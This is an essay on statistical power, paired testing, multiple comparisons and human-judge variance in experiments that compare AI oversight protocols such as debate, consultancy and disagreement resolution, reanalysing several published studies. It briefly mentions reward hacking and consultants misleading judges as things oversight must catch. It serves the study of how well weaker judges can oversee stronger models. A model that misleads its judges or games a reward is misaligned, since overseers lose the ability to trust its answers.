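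A ranking can be unreliable even when the discordance rate is low, because close competitors also have smaller gaps in score. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with a 322-question test set, reports that its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of questions. At its stricter significance level of 1%, the minimum detectable difference is also 3.6 points, so nearly every disagreement would have to favor the same system. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 questions, so two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points. *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language.

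Common software makes it easy to underestimate how many questions are needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) works through an example with two models whose accuracies are 65% and 60% and whose scores have a correlation of 0.3. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes 1,028 questions. A researcher who takes the sample size per group from G*Power or R's pwr package, which both assume independent groups here, and multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets 515. This is too low because the per-group figure already leaves out half of the variance in the difference.

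The table also assumes that questions are independent. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro by subject and found that this assumption can matter a great deal for paired differences. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and treating the 14 subjects as a sample of those the test might have included raises the requirement to 13,621 questions. The same problem would arise on Diamond if debate helped mainly in physics.

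### How much repeated answers help

Discordant questions have two sources. Protocols may differ in how likely they are to get a particular question right, and each protocol's answer also varies by chance from run to run. Miller's sample-size formula separates them:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference that the experiment should detect with 80% power. The first term in the second bracket, ω², is the variance across questions of the difference between the two protocols' expected scores. It is zero if debate adds the same amount on every question, and large if debate helps on some questions and hurts on others. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each protocol's score across repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question under each protocol. With one answer per question under each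 protocol, the bracket equals the discordance rate minus δ², which is why the two approaches agree.

Miller applies the formula to a test of 198 questions, with σ_A² and σ_B² at 1/6 and ω² at 1/9. Going from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, about as much as tripling the number of questions would. Even unlimited answers would only reduce it to about 6.6 points, because repetition does not shrink ω².

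Miller's example makes a small slip in setting ω² to 1/9. The example is supposed to describe two models whose expected scores have a correlation of 0.5, which would make ω² equal to 1/12, while 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third. With the correct value, the three figures are 12.9, 6.8 and 5.7 points. The slip also affects Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. With ω² at 1/12, it takes about 730. But both numbers assume no answer-sampling noise. With one answer per question and the variances above, detecting a 3-point difference would take more than 3,500 questions with either value of ω².

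Wang measured both kinds of noise for pairs of real models across many benchmarks, and found that the total is surprisingly predictable. The variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. The unpaired calculation gives about twice that. Comparing models question by question is therefore typically worth as much as doubling the number of questions. Kotawala's results agree. In 40 comparisons among five open models, the paired test needed fewer questions than an unpaired one by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

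At 70% accuracy, Wang's rule implies that about 21% of questions are discordant, so the 20% column of the table is a reasonable first guess for a comparison on Diamond.

Wang also found that answer-sampling noise usually exceeds question-sampling noise in paired comparisons. The same questions tend to be hard for models of similar overall accuracy, so pairing largely cancels the variation in difficulty but not the chance variation in the models' answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each problem, the standard error from answer sampling was typically at least twice that from question sampling. Wang illustrates the effect on a set close to Diamond's size with figures for HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, assuming an accuracy of about 50%.

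| Analysis of HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column gives thresholds for significance, so the differences detectable with 80% power are about 40% larger. Pairing and averaging together lower the thresholds much more than either does alone.

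The effect is strongest for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The difference was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis, and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Wang's online tables give a paired standard error of 1.9 points for training runs on this benchmark, whereas question sampling alone would produce a standard error of only 0.22 points.

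Repetition may help less when comparing oversight protocols. Two checkpoints of one model have nearly the same strengths, whereas a debate is supposed to change which questions a judge can answer. If its effect varies widely between questions, ω² is large and repetition cannot remove it. Each repetition also has to cover the whole protocol, because running the judge ten times on the same transcript averages out the judge's variation but not the variation in what the debaters argue.

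Wang notes an exception for multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing, where the noise is closer to that of unrelated answers. A weak judge choosing between two options without help may be in this position. If the judge guesses at random, half of the questions will be discordant on average, however accurate the other protocol is. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable difference on Diamond is then about 14 points. Repeated answers are especially useful in this case because random guessing produces only answer-sampling noise.

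### Scores from 74% to 80% for one model

In a post for its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, Epoch AI describes running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Scores also varied within this range when Epoch AI kept the same implementation.

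Six points is about 12 of the 198 questions. At these accuracies, an unpaired test with one answer per question would require a difference of 8.3 points for significance. A paired test would find 6 points significant if fewer than about 39 questions were discordant. Wang's rule predicts about 35 at an accuracy of 77%, so a paired test of the highest score against the lowest would be near the threshold for significance. Epoch AI reports neither the discordant questions nor which test it used. The highest and lowest of several scores also tend to differ more than two scores chosen in advance, so a single p-value for that pair would overstate the evidence.

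Scores varied even when the setup was unchanged, which is better evidence that chance could account for the whole range. One prompt could still be several points better than another, since this experiment would probably not have detected a difference of that size. A 6-point change is as large as many of the effects oversight researchers might hope to find, so a comparison between protocols should keep the prompt format and temperature fixed.

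### When "not significant" becomes "no difference"

Debate alone was right on 25 questions and the other protocol alone on 15, which gave an interval for debate's gain of −1.2 to +11.3 points. A researcher who reports that debate "did not improve accuracy" has picked zero, a value near the bottom of that range. The data are equally compatible with a gain of 10 points, which would make debate very useful. Even if the two protocols had scored the same, and 20% of questions had been answered correctly by only one of them, the interval would extend 6.2 points in each direction.

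To argue that two protocols are practically equal, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 3 points and 20% discordance, this would take at least 850 questions, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which studies how the stored memories of language models drift when a different model uses them, interprets a non-significant result correctly. One of its comparisons, on 172 items, found a non-significant effect of 0.009 on its measure of drift. The smallest effect that comparison could have detected with 80% power was about 0.033. The paper concludes that its data cannot distinguish no effect from one too small to detect, and that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

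Kotawala applied similar reasoning to public leaderboards. In 11 of the 40 comparisons among open models, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. This was true of every pair that differed by 2 points or less and of no pair that differed by more than 5. Such a result means that the benchmark is too small to support a claim about a gap of that size, but Kotawala stresses that it doesn't mean the models are equal.

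Card and colleagues advise against calculating a finished experiment's power from its observed difference, which only restates the p-value. For a result exactly at the 5% threshold, the calculation always gives a power of about 50%. A researcher should instead start from the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and take the discordance rate from earlier data or a pilot experiment.

### When significant results are too large

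Low power also exaggerates the gains that do reach significance, even when experimenters follow the correct statistical procedure. Suppose debate truly adds 3 points and the standard error is 3.2 points, as it is on Diamond with 20% discordance. An observed gain would have to exceed 6.3 points, more than twice the true gain, to be significant. About 15% of such experiments would find a significant gain, and the average gain they reported would be 7.9 points.

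Card and colleagues, following the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, call this a Type M (magnitude) error. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign. In the example above, about 1% of significant results would wrongly show debate doing harm, and that share would rise to nearly 20% if the true gain were only 1 point.

If researchers mainly publish significant results, the literature will contain the exaggerated estimates and few of the smaller ones that would balance them. A second team that plans its experiment around the published gain of 7.9 points will use too few questions and probably find nothing significant. The first result may then seem false, when the effect was real but smaller than reported.

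Card and colleagues found conditions that favour such errors in GLUE, a collection of language tasks that researchers once used to compare leading models. Its smallest test set, WNLI, has 147 questions. They estimated that a new model would have had to beat the best model at the time by about 5.3 points for the improvement to be detectable with 80% power. Published papers claimed improvements on WNLI that averaged 1.7 points. Card and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed reported no significance test on the test set, and estimated that only about half of the claimed improvements would have passed one.

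A 198-question experiment that finds a gain just above the significance threshold is better evidence that a gain exists than of how large it is. The 95% confidence interval is more informative than the single estimate, but if power is low and researchers look only at significant results, far fewer than 95% of such intervals will contain the true value. Repeating the experiment on new questions, and reporting the result whatever it is, avoids this problem.

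### When researchers test many conditions

Oversight experiments rarely compare only two conditions. A team may vary the number of debate rounds, the judge model, the debaters and the prompt. Suppose it compares ten versions of debate with direct answering, and none has any effect. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is about 40%. Because the tests share a baseline, they are somewhat dependent, which usually lowers this figure, but it remains far above 5%.

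Choosing the best version also inflates its score. Even if all ten versions truly performed no differently from direct answering, the highest-scoring one would beat it by about 3.5 points on average, assuming a standard error of 3.2 points for each comparison and independent errors in the eleven scores.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten tests, each p-value must be below 0.005. This raises the minimum detectable difference on Diamond at 20% discordance from 8.9 points to 11.6. Keeping it at 8.9 would take 1.7 times as many questions, or 2.1 times as many for the 40 comparisons in Kotawala's analysis. Holm's method controls the same risk and is somewhat less strict, because it applies the full correction only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others.

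A small question set can support few such tests. A team with 198 questions does better to name one main comparison in advance, test it at the 5% level, and present the others as exploratory. Correcting only for the comparisons in the final paper is not enough if the team tried others and dropped them.

Repeatedly checking the results of one comparison causes the same problem. If a team checks the p-value after every batch of questions and stops once it falls below 0.05, each check adds to the chance of a false positive. Kotawala calculates that a test that stays valid however often the team checks needs about twice as many questions on MMLU-Pro. Another solution is to plan a few checks in advance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for factors that influence language models' decisions without appearing in their explanations, uses McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction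 and tests in stages. Its O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are very strict in the early stages and less strict towards the end.

The search found 52 biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points. Only 35 of them have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, even though the corrected tests were stricter than an ordinary 5% test. This is probably because the intervals were computed with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two independent groups and ignores the pairing that McNemar's test uses.

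## Human judges as a second source of uncertainty

The calculations so far treat the judge as a fixed part of the protocol, which is reasonable when the judge is a language model. Human judges, like the questions, are a sample, because researchers recruit only a few of the many people they could have recruited. A finding about debate then has to extend to other judges as well as other questions, so its standard error has to allow for both samples.

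### The mistake Clark described

Psychologists who study language ran into this problem first. Suppose 60 people try to memorise 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and most of them remember more of the nouns. The usual test compares each person's average for nouns with their average for verbs. A significant result means that another 60 people would probably also do better on these nouns, but it doesn't show that nouns in general are easier to remember, because these 20 may happen to be short or vivid. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that researchers were treating the words they had picked as if they were the whole language, and called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Wolsiefer explains, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, that such results apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same items.

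If researchers instead average over people and compare the items, their conclusions hold only for the people tested, as *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* points out. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated both kinds of test and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rates could be at least ten times the intended rate.

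Psychologists continued to make this mistake after Clark's warning. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny wrote that they still seldom accounted for the sampling of items. The paper recommended mixed models, which jointly estimate the variation between people and between items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most researchers would distrust a brain-imaging study with five people in each condition, yet many use equally few stimuli.

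### Three parts of the variance

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out the standard error of a difference between two conditions for 15 experimental designs. One of these suits oversight experiments well. Every judge works under both protocols and every question appears under both, but no judge sees the same question twice. The variance then has three parts:

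variance of the difference = ω_Q²/n + ω_J²/m + 4σ²/N

Here n is the number of questions, m the number of judges and N the total number of judgments, half of them under each protocol. ω_Q² is the variance between questions in how much debate helps, which is Miller's ω² from the previous section. ω_J² is the variance between judges in how much debate helps them. σ² is the remaining variance of a single judgment, which includes lapses of attention and whether a judge happens to know about a particular subject. The judges' general skill cancels out, just as the questions' difficulty does.

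As a hypothetical example, suppose the benefit of debate has a standard deviation of 20 points between questions and 10 points between judges, and σ² is 0.16. Each judge answers 20 questions, ten under each protocol.

| Judges | Judgments | Standard error, 50 questions | Minimum detectable difference | Standard error, 198 questions | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 5.4 points | 15.1 | 4.8 points | 13.4 |
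| 50 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.8 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Adding judges reduces the second and third parts of the variance but not the first, so the standard error cannot fall below ω_Q/√n. With 50 questions, going from 100 judges to 500 lowers the minimum detectable difference by only 1.5 points. Keeping 100 judges and doubling the number of questions lowers it slightly more, to 8.0 points, with the same total number of judgments.

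The same floor also limits statistical power. If debate truly adds 5 points, an experiment on 50 questions has at most a 42% chance of detecting the gain, however many judges take part. Westfall, Kenny and Judd described this limit in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (2014). Judd and colleagues say it surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will give them adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis of a field where the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets for them to respond to.

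An analysis that averages over questions hides the minimum standard error set by the number of questions. With 500 judges and 50 questions, a test based only on the spread between judges would give a standard error of about 1 point, when the true figure is 3.0. If debate made no difference over the wider population of questions, the result would still be significant about half the time.

Oversight researchers are likely to run into this floor because judges cost less than validated questions. In the largest experiment discussed below, average pay for judges ranged from £10 to £20 an hour, compared with almost $100 an hour for the people who wrote and checked GPQA.

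A team that cannot add more questions can at least use all the ones it has. In this example, the minimum detectable difference is 14.9 points if 50 judges all answer the same 20 questions, and 9.0 points if the team spreads the same 1,000 judgments over all 198 questions.

### Why a person cannot judge a question twice

A human judge can give only one fresh answer to each question, because a person who has read a debate remembers the arguments, and they will influence any later answer. Researchers therefore cannot count the questions that the same person gets right with debate and wrong with consultancy. They can do this with a language model, which can judge a question under both protocols with no memory of the first attempt.

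Researchers can still compare protocols question by question across different judges. In a counterbalanced design, half of the judges see the first half of the questions with debate and the second half with consultancy, and the other judges do the reverse. The formula above is for this design. It is less precise than having every judge answer every question under both protocols, partly because a judge's special knowledge of one question no longer cancels out.

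When judges work under both protocols, their experience with one can affect how they judge under the other. If a consultant has just misled a judge, the judge may be more suspicious of the next debate. Judges also improve with practice, so if they all started with direct answering and then moved on to debate, researchers would mistake the benefit of practice for a benefit of debate. Randomising the order balances the effect of practice but doesn't remove every influence of one protocol on the next.

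Assigning each judge to a single protocol avoids these carry-over effects, but differences in skill no longer cancel, because one protocol may get the better judges by chance. If skill varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second part of the variance becomes four times as large. With 100 judges and 198 questions, the minimum detectable difference rises from 7.0 points to 8.5.

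Judges can also answer a question alone, see a debate and then answer it again. Each judge then serves as their own baseline, and McNemar's test applies. But this measures the benefit of debate over no help, and some judges might have changed their minds anyway on a second look. Showing that debate is better than consultancy requires a second group that goes through the same steps with a consultant.

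### Early experiments with human judges

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, one judge could shift a group's average by several points. They dropped one high scorer from each group of five. Keeping those two would have raised average unaided accuracy from 57% to about 62% on the exam questions, and from 49% to about 57% on reading comprehension. With four judges left in each group, uncertainty about judges is large however many questions they answer. If judges' true skill varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the average judge extends about 16 points either way.

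Judges' prior knowledge also affects the results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. They suggest that some of the benefit came from a strategy of answering when participants knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Judges who know less would gain less from that strategy, and so would anyone supervising a model that already knows everything they know. In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave them questions chosen to be hard without specialist knowledge. Reading the model's arguments for both answers gave no overall advantage, though it helped when the model was wrong.

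Michael and colleagues reported that judges who could not read the stories behind the questions were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy. If all judgments were independent, a gap of that size would need about 125 judgments per protocol to be significant. If each judge instead made 20 judgments under a single protocol, and any two by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the experiment would need nearly twice as many. Asking several questions about the same story would add another source of correlation, since a judge who follows one debate learns part of the plot.

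In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against 60% for a naive baseline. About 35 independent judgments per condition are enough to reliably detect a 28-point gap, so even substantial variation between judges is unlikely to explain it. But the debaters could quote a story that the judges had not read, and some of the gain comes from seeing those quotations.

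### Carro and colleagues' experiment

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests debate on human judges without using hidden text. Its 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, cover ten scientific and technological topics with ten subtopics each. One pair concerns US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned such flights, and the false one is that it funded research and then gave up on the idea as unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair.

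The experiment has 507 human judges in five conditions, although the group sizes given in the results or implied by their percentages add up to 493. Each judge chose a statement, saw one debate or consulted one model, and chose again. This procedure differs from that of *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), an earlier study of whether debate helps people with prior beliefs about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate so that no debate could influence the next.

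Their main result is that accuracy among 92 of these judges rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen judges changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. The published p-value of .028 is corrected for multiple tests. Without that correction, the exact McNemar p-value is about .003, so the evidence for some gain is strong if the 92 judgments are independent.

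The size of the gain is less certain. Two other groups first did exactly what these 92 judges did, then discussed the question with other people or with models. Adding their answers from before the discussion gives a larger sample. The intervals below treat all judges as independent.

| Condition | Judges | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
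| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | −2.5 points (−16.8 to +11.8) |
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | +16.3 (+6.6 to +26.0) |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | +11.0 (+3.1 to +19.0) |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | +3.8 (−6.7 to +14.3) |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 | +10.2 (+4.8 to +15.6) |

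The published headline figure is the largest of the three gains. The main group also started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other two started slightly above it, so the main group had more room to improve. A gain of about 10 points is a better estimate, and it still leaves judges at only 58.6% accuracy.

The evidence that debate helps more than consultancy is weaker. The main debate group gained 18.8 points more than the consultancy group, with an interval from 1.6 to 36.0. When all three debate groups are included, the advantage falls to 12.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 27.9. Most of that uncertainty comes from the consultancy group, which had 80 people. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant change in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ.

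Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief, but they did not account for the number of topics or items. Since participants received subtopics at random within each topic, the 92 judges in the main group probably saw only about 60 of the 100 items, with one or two judges for most of those items.

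The number of topics, ten, may matter more than the number of items. Each topic rests on one general fact, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and the debaters had to argue in line with it. Someone who learns from a debate that Concorde carried passengers can use that to reject false statements elsewhere in the topic. Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of one debate carries over to other subtopics, and suggest that it does. If so, the ten items in a topic are closely related, and a debater that argues one general fact unusually well could raise the scores on all ten.

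The McNemar test behind the main result ignores this grouping by topic. Carro and colleagues did account for topic in the carry-over experiment, where the interval for final accuracy was 49% to 67%. An interval that ignores topic is about as wide, which is mildly reassuring, but ten topics are too few to estimate the effect of grouping well. Among their model judges, answers on the same topic had a correlation of at most 0.04.

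If the human judges' gains were correlated to that degree, the interval for the main group would widen to between 3.5 and 29.2 points, after also allowing for there being only ten topics. The interval for all 324 judges would run from 0.8 to 19.5 points. The correlation affects the larger sample more because it has about 32 judges per topic instead of nine, and each extra judge on the same topic adds less new information. Even with unlimited judges, the standard error would stay above 3 points. Adding new topics would lower that limit, but adding subtopics within the same ten might not lower it much.

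The exclusions also affect who counts as a judge. About 690 people took part, and Carro and colleagues removed roughly a quarter, either for finishing too quickly or for failing an attention check. They also dropped some responses at random to balance the numbers of people who began with true and false beliefs. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so if one protocol was harder to follow, the check could have removed more of its weaker judges. This would bias the comparison between protocols, and standard errors don't account for that bias.

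No specialists checked the 100 items, so they are not validated in the sense that GPQA Diamond is. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves. The judges' near-chance accuracy before the debates is evidence that the items were difficult, but not that the answer key is correct. One of the general statements counted as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but a specialist might want to know which organs, and whether they work, before agreeing.

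## How well published experiments separate oversight protocols

In experiments with model judges, which need no human participants, the number of questions usually limits what researchers can detect. Three such experiments used between 72 and 976 questions per comparison.

### Debate against direct answering on nine tasks

The 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and about 5 million model calls in total. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as judges. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a source text. In five others, including GPQA, the judge and debaters had the same information. The ninth task used images.

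On a single task, a judge with 70% accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±8 points. If the judge is right under one protocol and wrong under the other on 20% of the questions, the smallest detectable difference in accuracy between debate and direct answering is 11 points. For a judge that can only guess without help, it is more than 17 points. The judge answered most questions twice, with the two options in opposite order, and averaging the two answers would lower these figures somewhat.

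The significance tests pool all tasks of one type. For the five tasks without a hidden text, this gives 640 questions and a minimum detectable difference of about 5 points. Each test is a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels "debate" and "direct answering" within each question, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

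On these five tasks, GPT-3.5 judged more accurately with debate than without help (p = 0.037). For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debates, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none.

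That conclusion is fair, but the two p-values are not evidence that debate helps GPT-3.5 more than Gemini 1.0 Pro, because they correspond to similar differences of 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors. The significant result is also no longer significant after correcting for testing four judges. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125, and the threshold under Holm's method would be at most 0.025 even if both negative results had smaller p-values. With 20% discordance, 2.1 standard errors is a gain of about 3.7 points.

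Pooling also estimates the average benefit over five tasks rather than the benefit on GPQA, which could be different. Debate could lose 5 points on GPQA and still show a pooled gain of 3.7 points if it gained about 6 points on each of the other four tasks. Those four cover school mathematics, general exam questions, common misconceptions and artificial logic puzzles, which are very different from graduate-level science.

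Kenton and colleagues plot accuracy on each task with error bars but give p-values only for the pooled groups. The separate error bars for GPQA are not enough to reconstruct a paired test, so the experiment doesn't establish whether debate helped on GPQA. The post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports that early attempts on GPQA failed when the models were only prompted, and that the set was too small for fine-tuning a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on debates as a remedy, so a small question set can prevent researchers from using a promising method as well as make it hard to test.

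The pooled standard error of about 1.8 points is appropriate for estimating the benefit of debate on these five tasks. If the five are treated as examples of the many tasks on which people might use debate, the standard error must also include the variation between tasks. For example, if the true benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error rises to 2.9 points, and a gain of 3.7 points is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

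The experiment also varied the debates, for example by using one round instead of three or having the debater choose the most persuasive of four drafts. None of these changes had a consistent effect. Kenton and colleagues call the results for rounds and drafts mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. But with 640 questions and 20% discordance, the interval around a difference of zero extends 3.5 points either way, so a modest benefit remains possible.

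Training may also make extra rounds more useful. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied debate as a source of training rewards, which the 2024 experiment left to future work. It reports tentative evidence that an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker.

### Disagreement resolution against debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to debate called disagreement resolution. Two strong models, called consultants, answer a question independently. In the debate condition, each defends its answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each reads the other's argument, identifies where they conflict, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the result and gives the final answer.

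The experiment uses only questions that exactly one of the two consultants in a pair initially answered correctly. This leaves 126 GPQA questions for one pair (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) and 101 for the other (GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking). The other questions come from SuperGPQA, a larger collection covering 285 graduate-level disciplines, and from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

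Discarding the other questions loses less information than one might expect from the small number that remain. When both consultants start with the same answer, they have no disagreement to debate or resolve, so those questions would provide little evidence about which protocol is better. But the filter makes the gains look larger, because a gain of 15 points on the disputed questions is a smaller gain on the whole benchmark. It also leaves out the questions that both consultants got wrong.

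Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve comparisons, by 12.9 points on average. Jiang and colleagues report 95% bootstrap intervals that exclude zero for all eight gains of 8 points or more, but they don't correct for running twelve tests. With a Bonferroni correction, a gain would have to be about 2.9 standard errors, instead of 1.96, for its interval to exclude zero.

The published results don't include the number of discordant questions, so the exact standard errors are unknown. The last two columns of the table give each gain in standard errors, first assuming that the results under the two protocols are unrelated, then assuming that pairing halves the variance, as Wang found it typically does.

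| Consultants | Questions | Judge | Debate | Resolution | Gain | Standard errors, unrelated | Standard errors, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude | GPQA (126) | GPT-4o-mini | 63.9% | 67.5% | +3.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, Claude | GPQA (126) | Gemma-3-4B | 50.0% | 65.9% | +15.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, Claude | SuperGPQA (153) | GPT-4o-mini | 68.3% | 64.7% | −3.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
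| GPT-4o, Claude | SuperGPQA (153) | Gemma-3-4B | 52.0% | 64.7% | +12.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, Claude | HLE (88) | GPT-4o-mini | 34.7% | 38.6% | +3.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o, Claude | HLE (88) | Gemma-3-4B | 44.3% | 37.5% | −6.8 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| GLM, Kimi | GPQA (101) | GPT-4o-mini | 69.2% | 77.2% | +8.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| GLM, Kimi | GPQA (101) | Gemma-3-4B | 46.8% | 74.3% | +27.5 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| GLM, Kimi | SuperGPQA (72) | GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 66.2% | +24.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
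| GLM, Kimi | SuperGPQA (72) | Gemma-3-4B | 46.2% | 66.7% | +20.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| GLM, Kimi | HLE (80) | GPT-4o-mini | 32.6% | 58.8% | +26.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| GLM, Kimi | HLE (80) | Gemma-3-4B | 41.3% | 62.5% | +21.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The three gains above 24 points survive the correction under either assumption. The four between 12.7 and 21.2 points survive only if pairing reduced the noise about as much as it usually does. That seems likely, because each debate score averages two runs with the debaters in opposite order, which also reduces noise. The 24.5-point gain is less secure than it looks, because six of its 72 debates failed to finish. Had the judge been right in all six, the gain would shrink to about 19 points.

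The gain of 8.0 points is almost certainly not significant after correction. Its standard error must have been below about 4.1 points for the uncorrected interval to exclude zero, but would have had to be below 2.8 to pass the corrected threshold. That is possible only if debate was better on almost none of the 101 questions. So on GPQA, the gain of 27.5 points is secure, the gain of 15.9 is probably real, and the gains of 3.6 and 8.0 could be chance.

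Two further results in the paper indicate that the smaller differences are unstable. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on subsets in which each consultant was initially right about half the time. They describe the effect as limited, but the twelve gains changed by 8 points on average, and a loss of 3.6 points on SuperGPQA became a gain of 9.0. Some of that change may be a real effect of the new balance. They also varied how persuasive or agreeable the consultants were in disagreement resolution on the 126 GPQA questions. The number of correct answers ranged from 84 to 90, and they saw no meaningful improvement. That spread of 4.8 points is larger than the 3.6-point gain over debate.

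Statistical significance also doesn't show what caused the gains. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants reached agreement in 607 cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of them. The protocol's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the consultants agree on the right answer. A judge that always accepted the better consultant's first answer would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly above the 62.1% for disagreement resolution. Such a judge would need to know which consultant was better, but testing both on a modest number of questions with known answers could show that.

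Debate was also a weak baseline in this experiment. Its average accuracy was 49.2%, about what a judge would get by choosing at random between the two consultants' answers. The judge averaged 57.0% after reading independent arguments from both consultants, who did not interact. Against that baseline, disagreement resolution's average gain falls from 12.9 points to 5.1, and with GPT-4o and Claude on HLE it did about 19 points worse.

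### A critic on code and logic problems

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided the shortage of expert-checked questions by using problems that a program can grade. They surveyed benchmarks and rejected most as saturated or noisily labelled. They chose CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. They sampled 1,000 coding problems, leaving 976 after timeouts were removed, and used all 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set.

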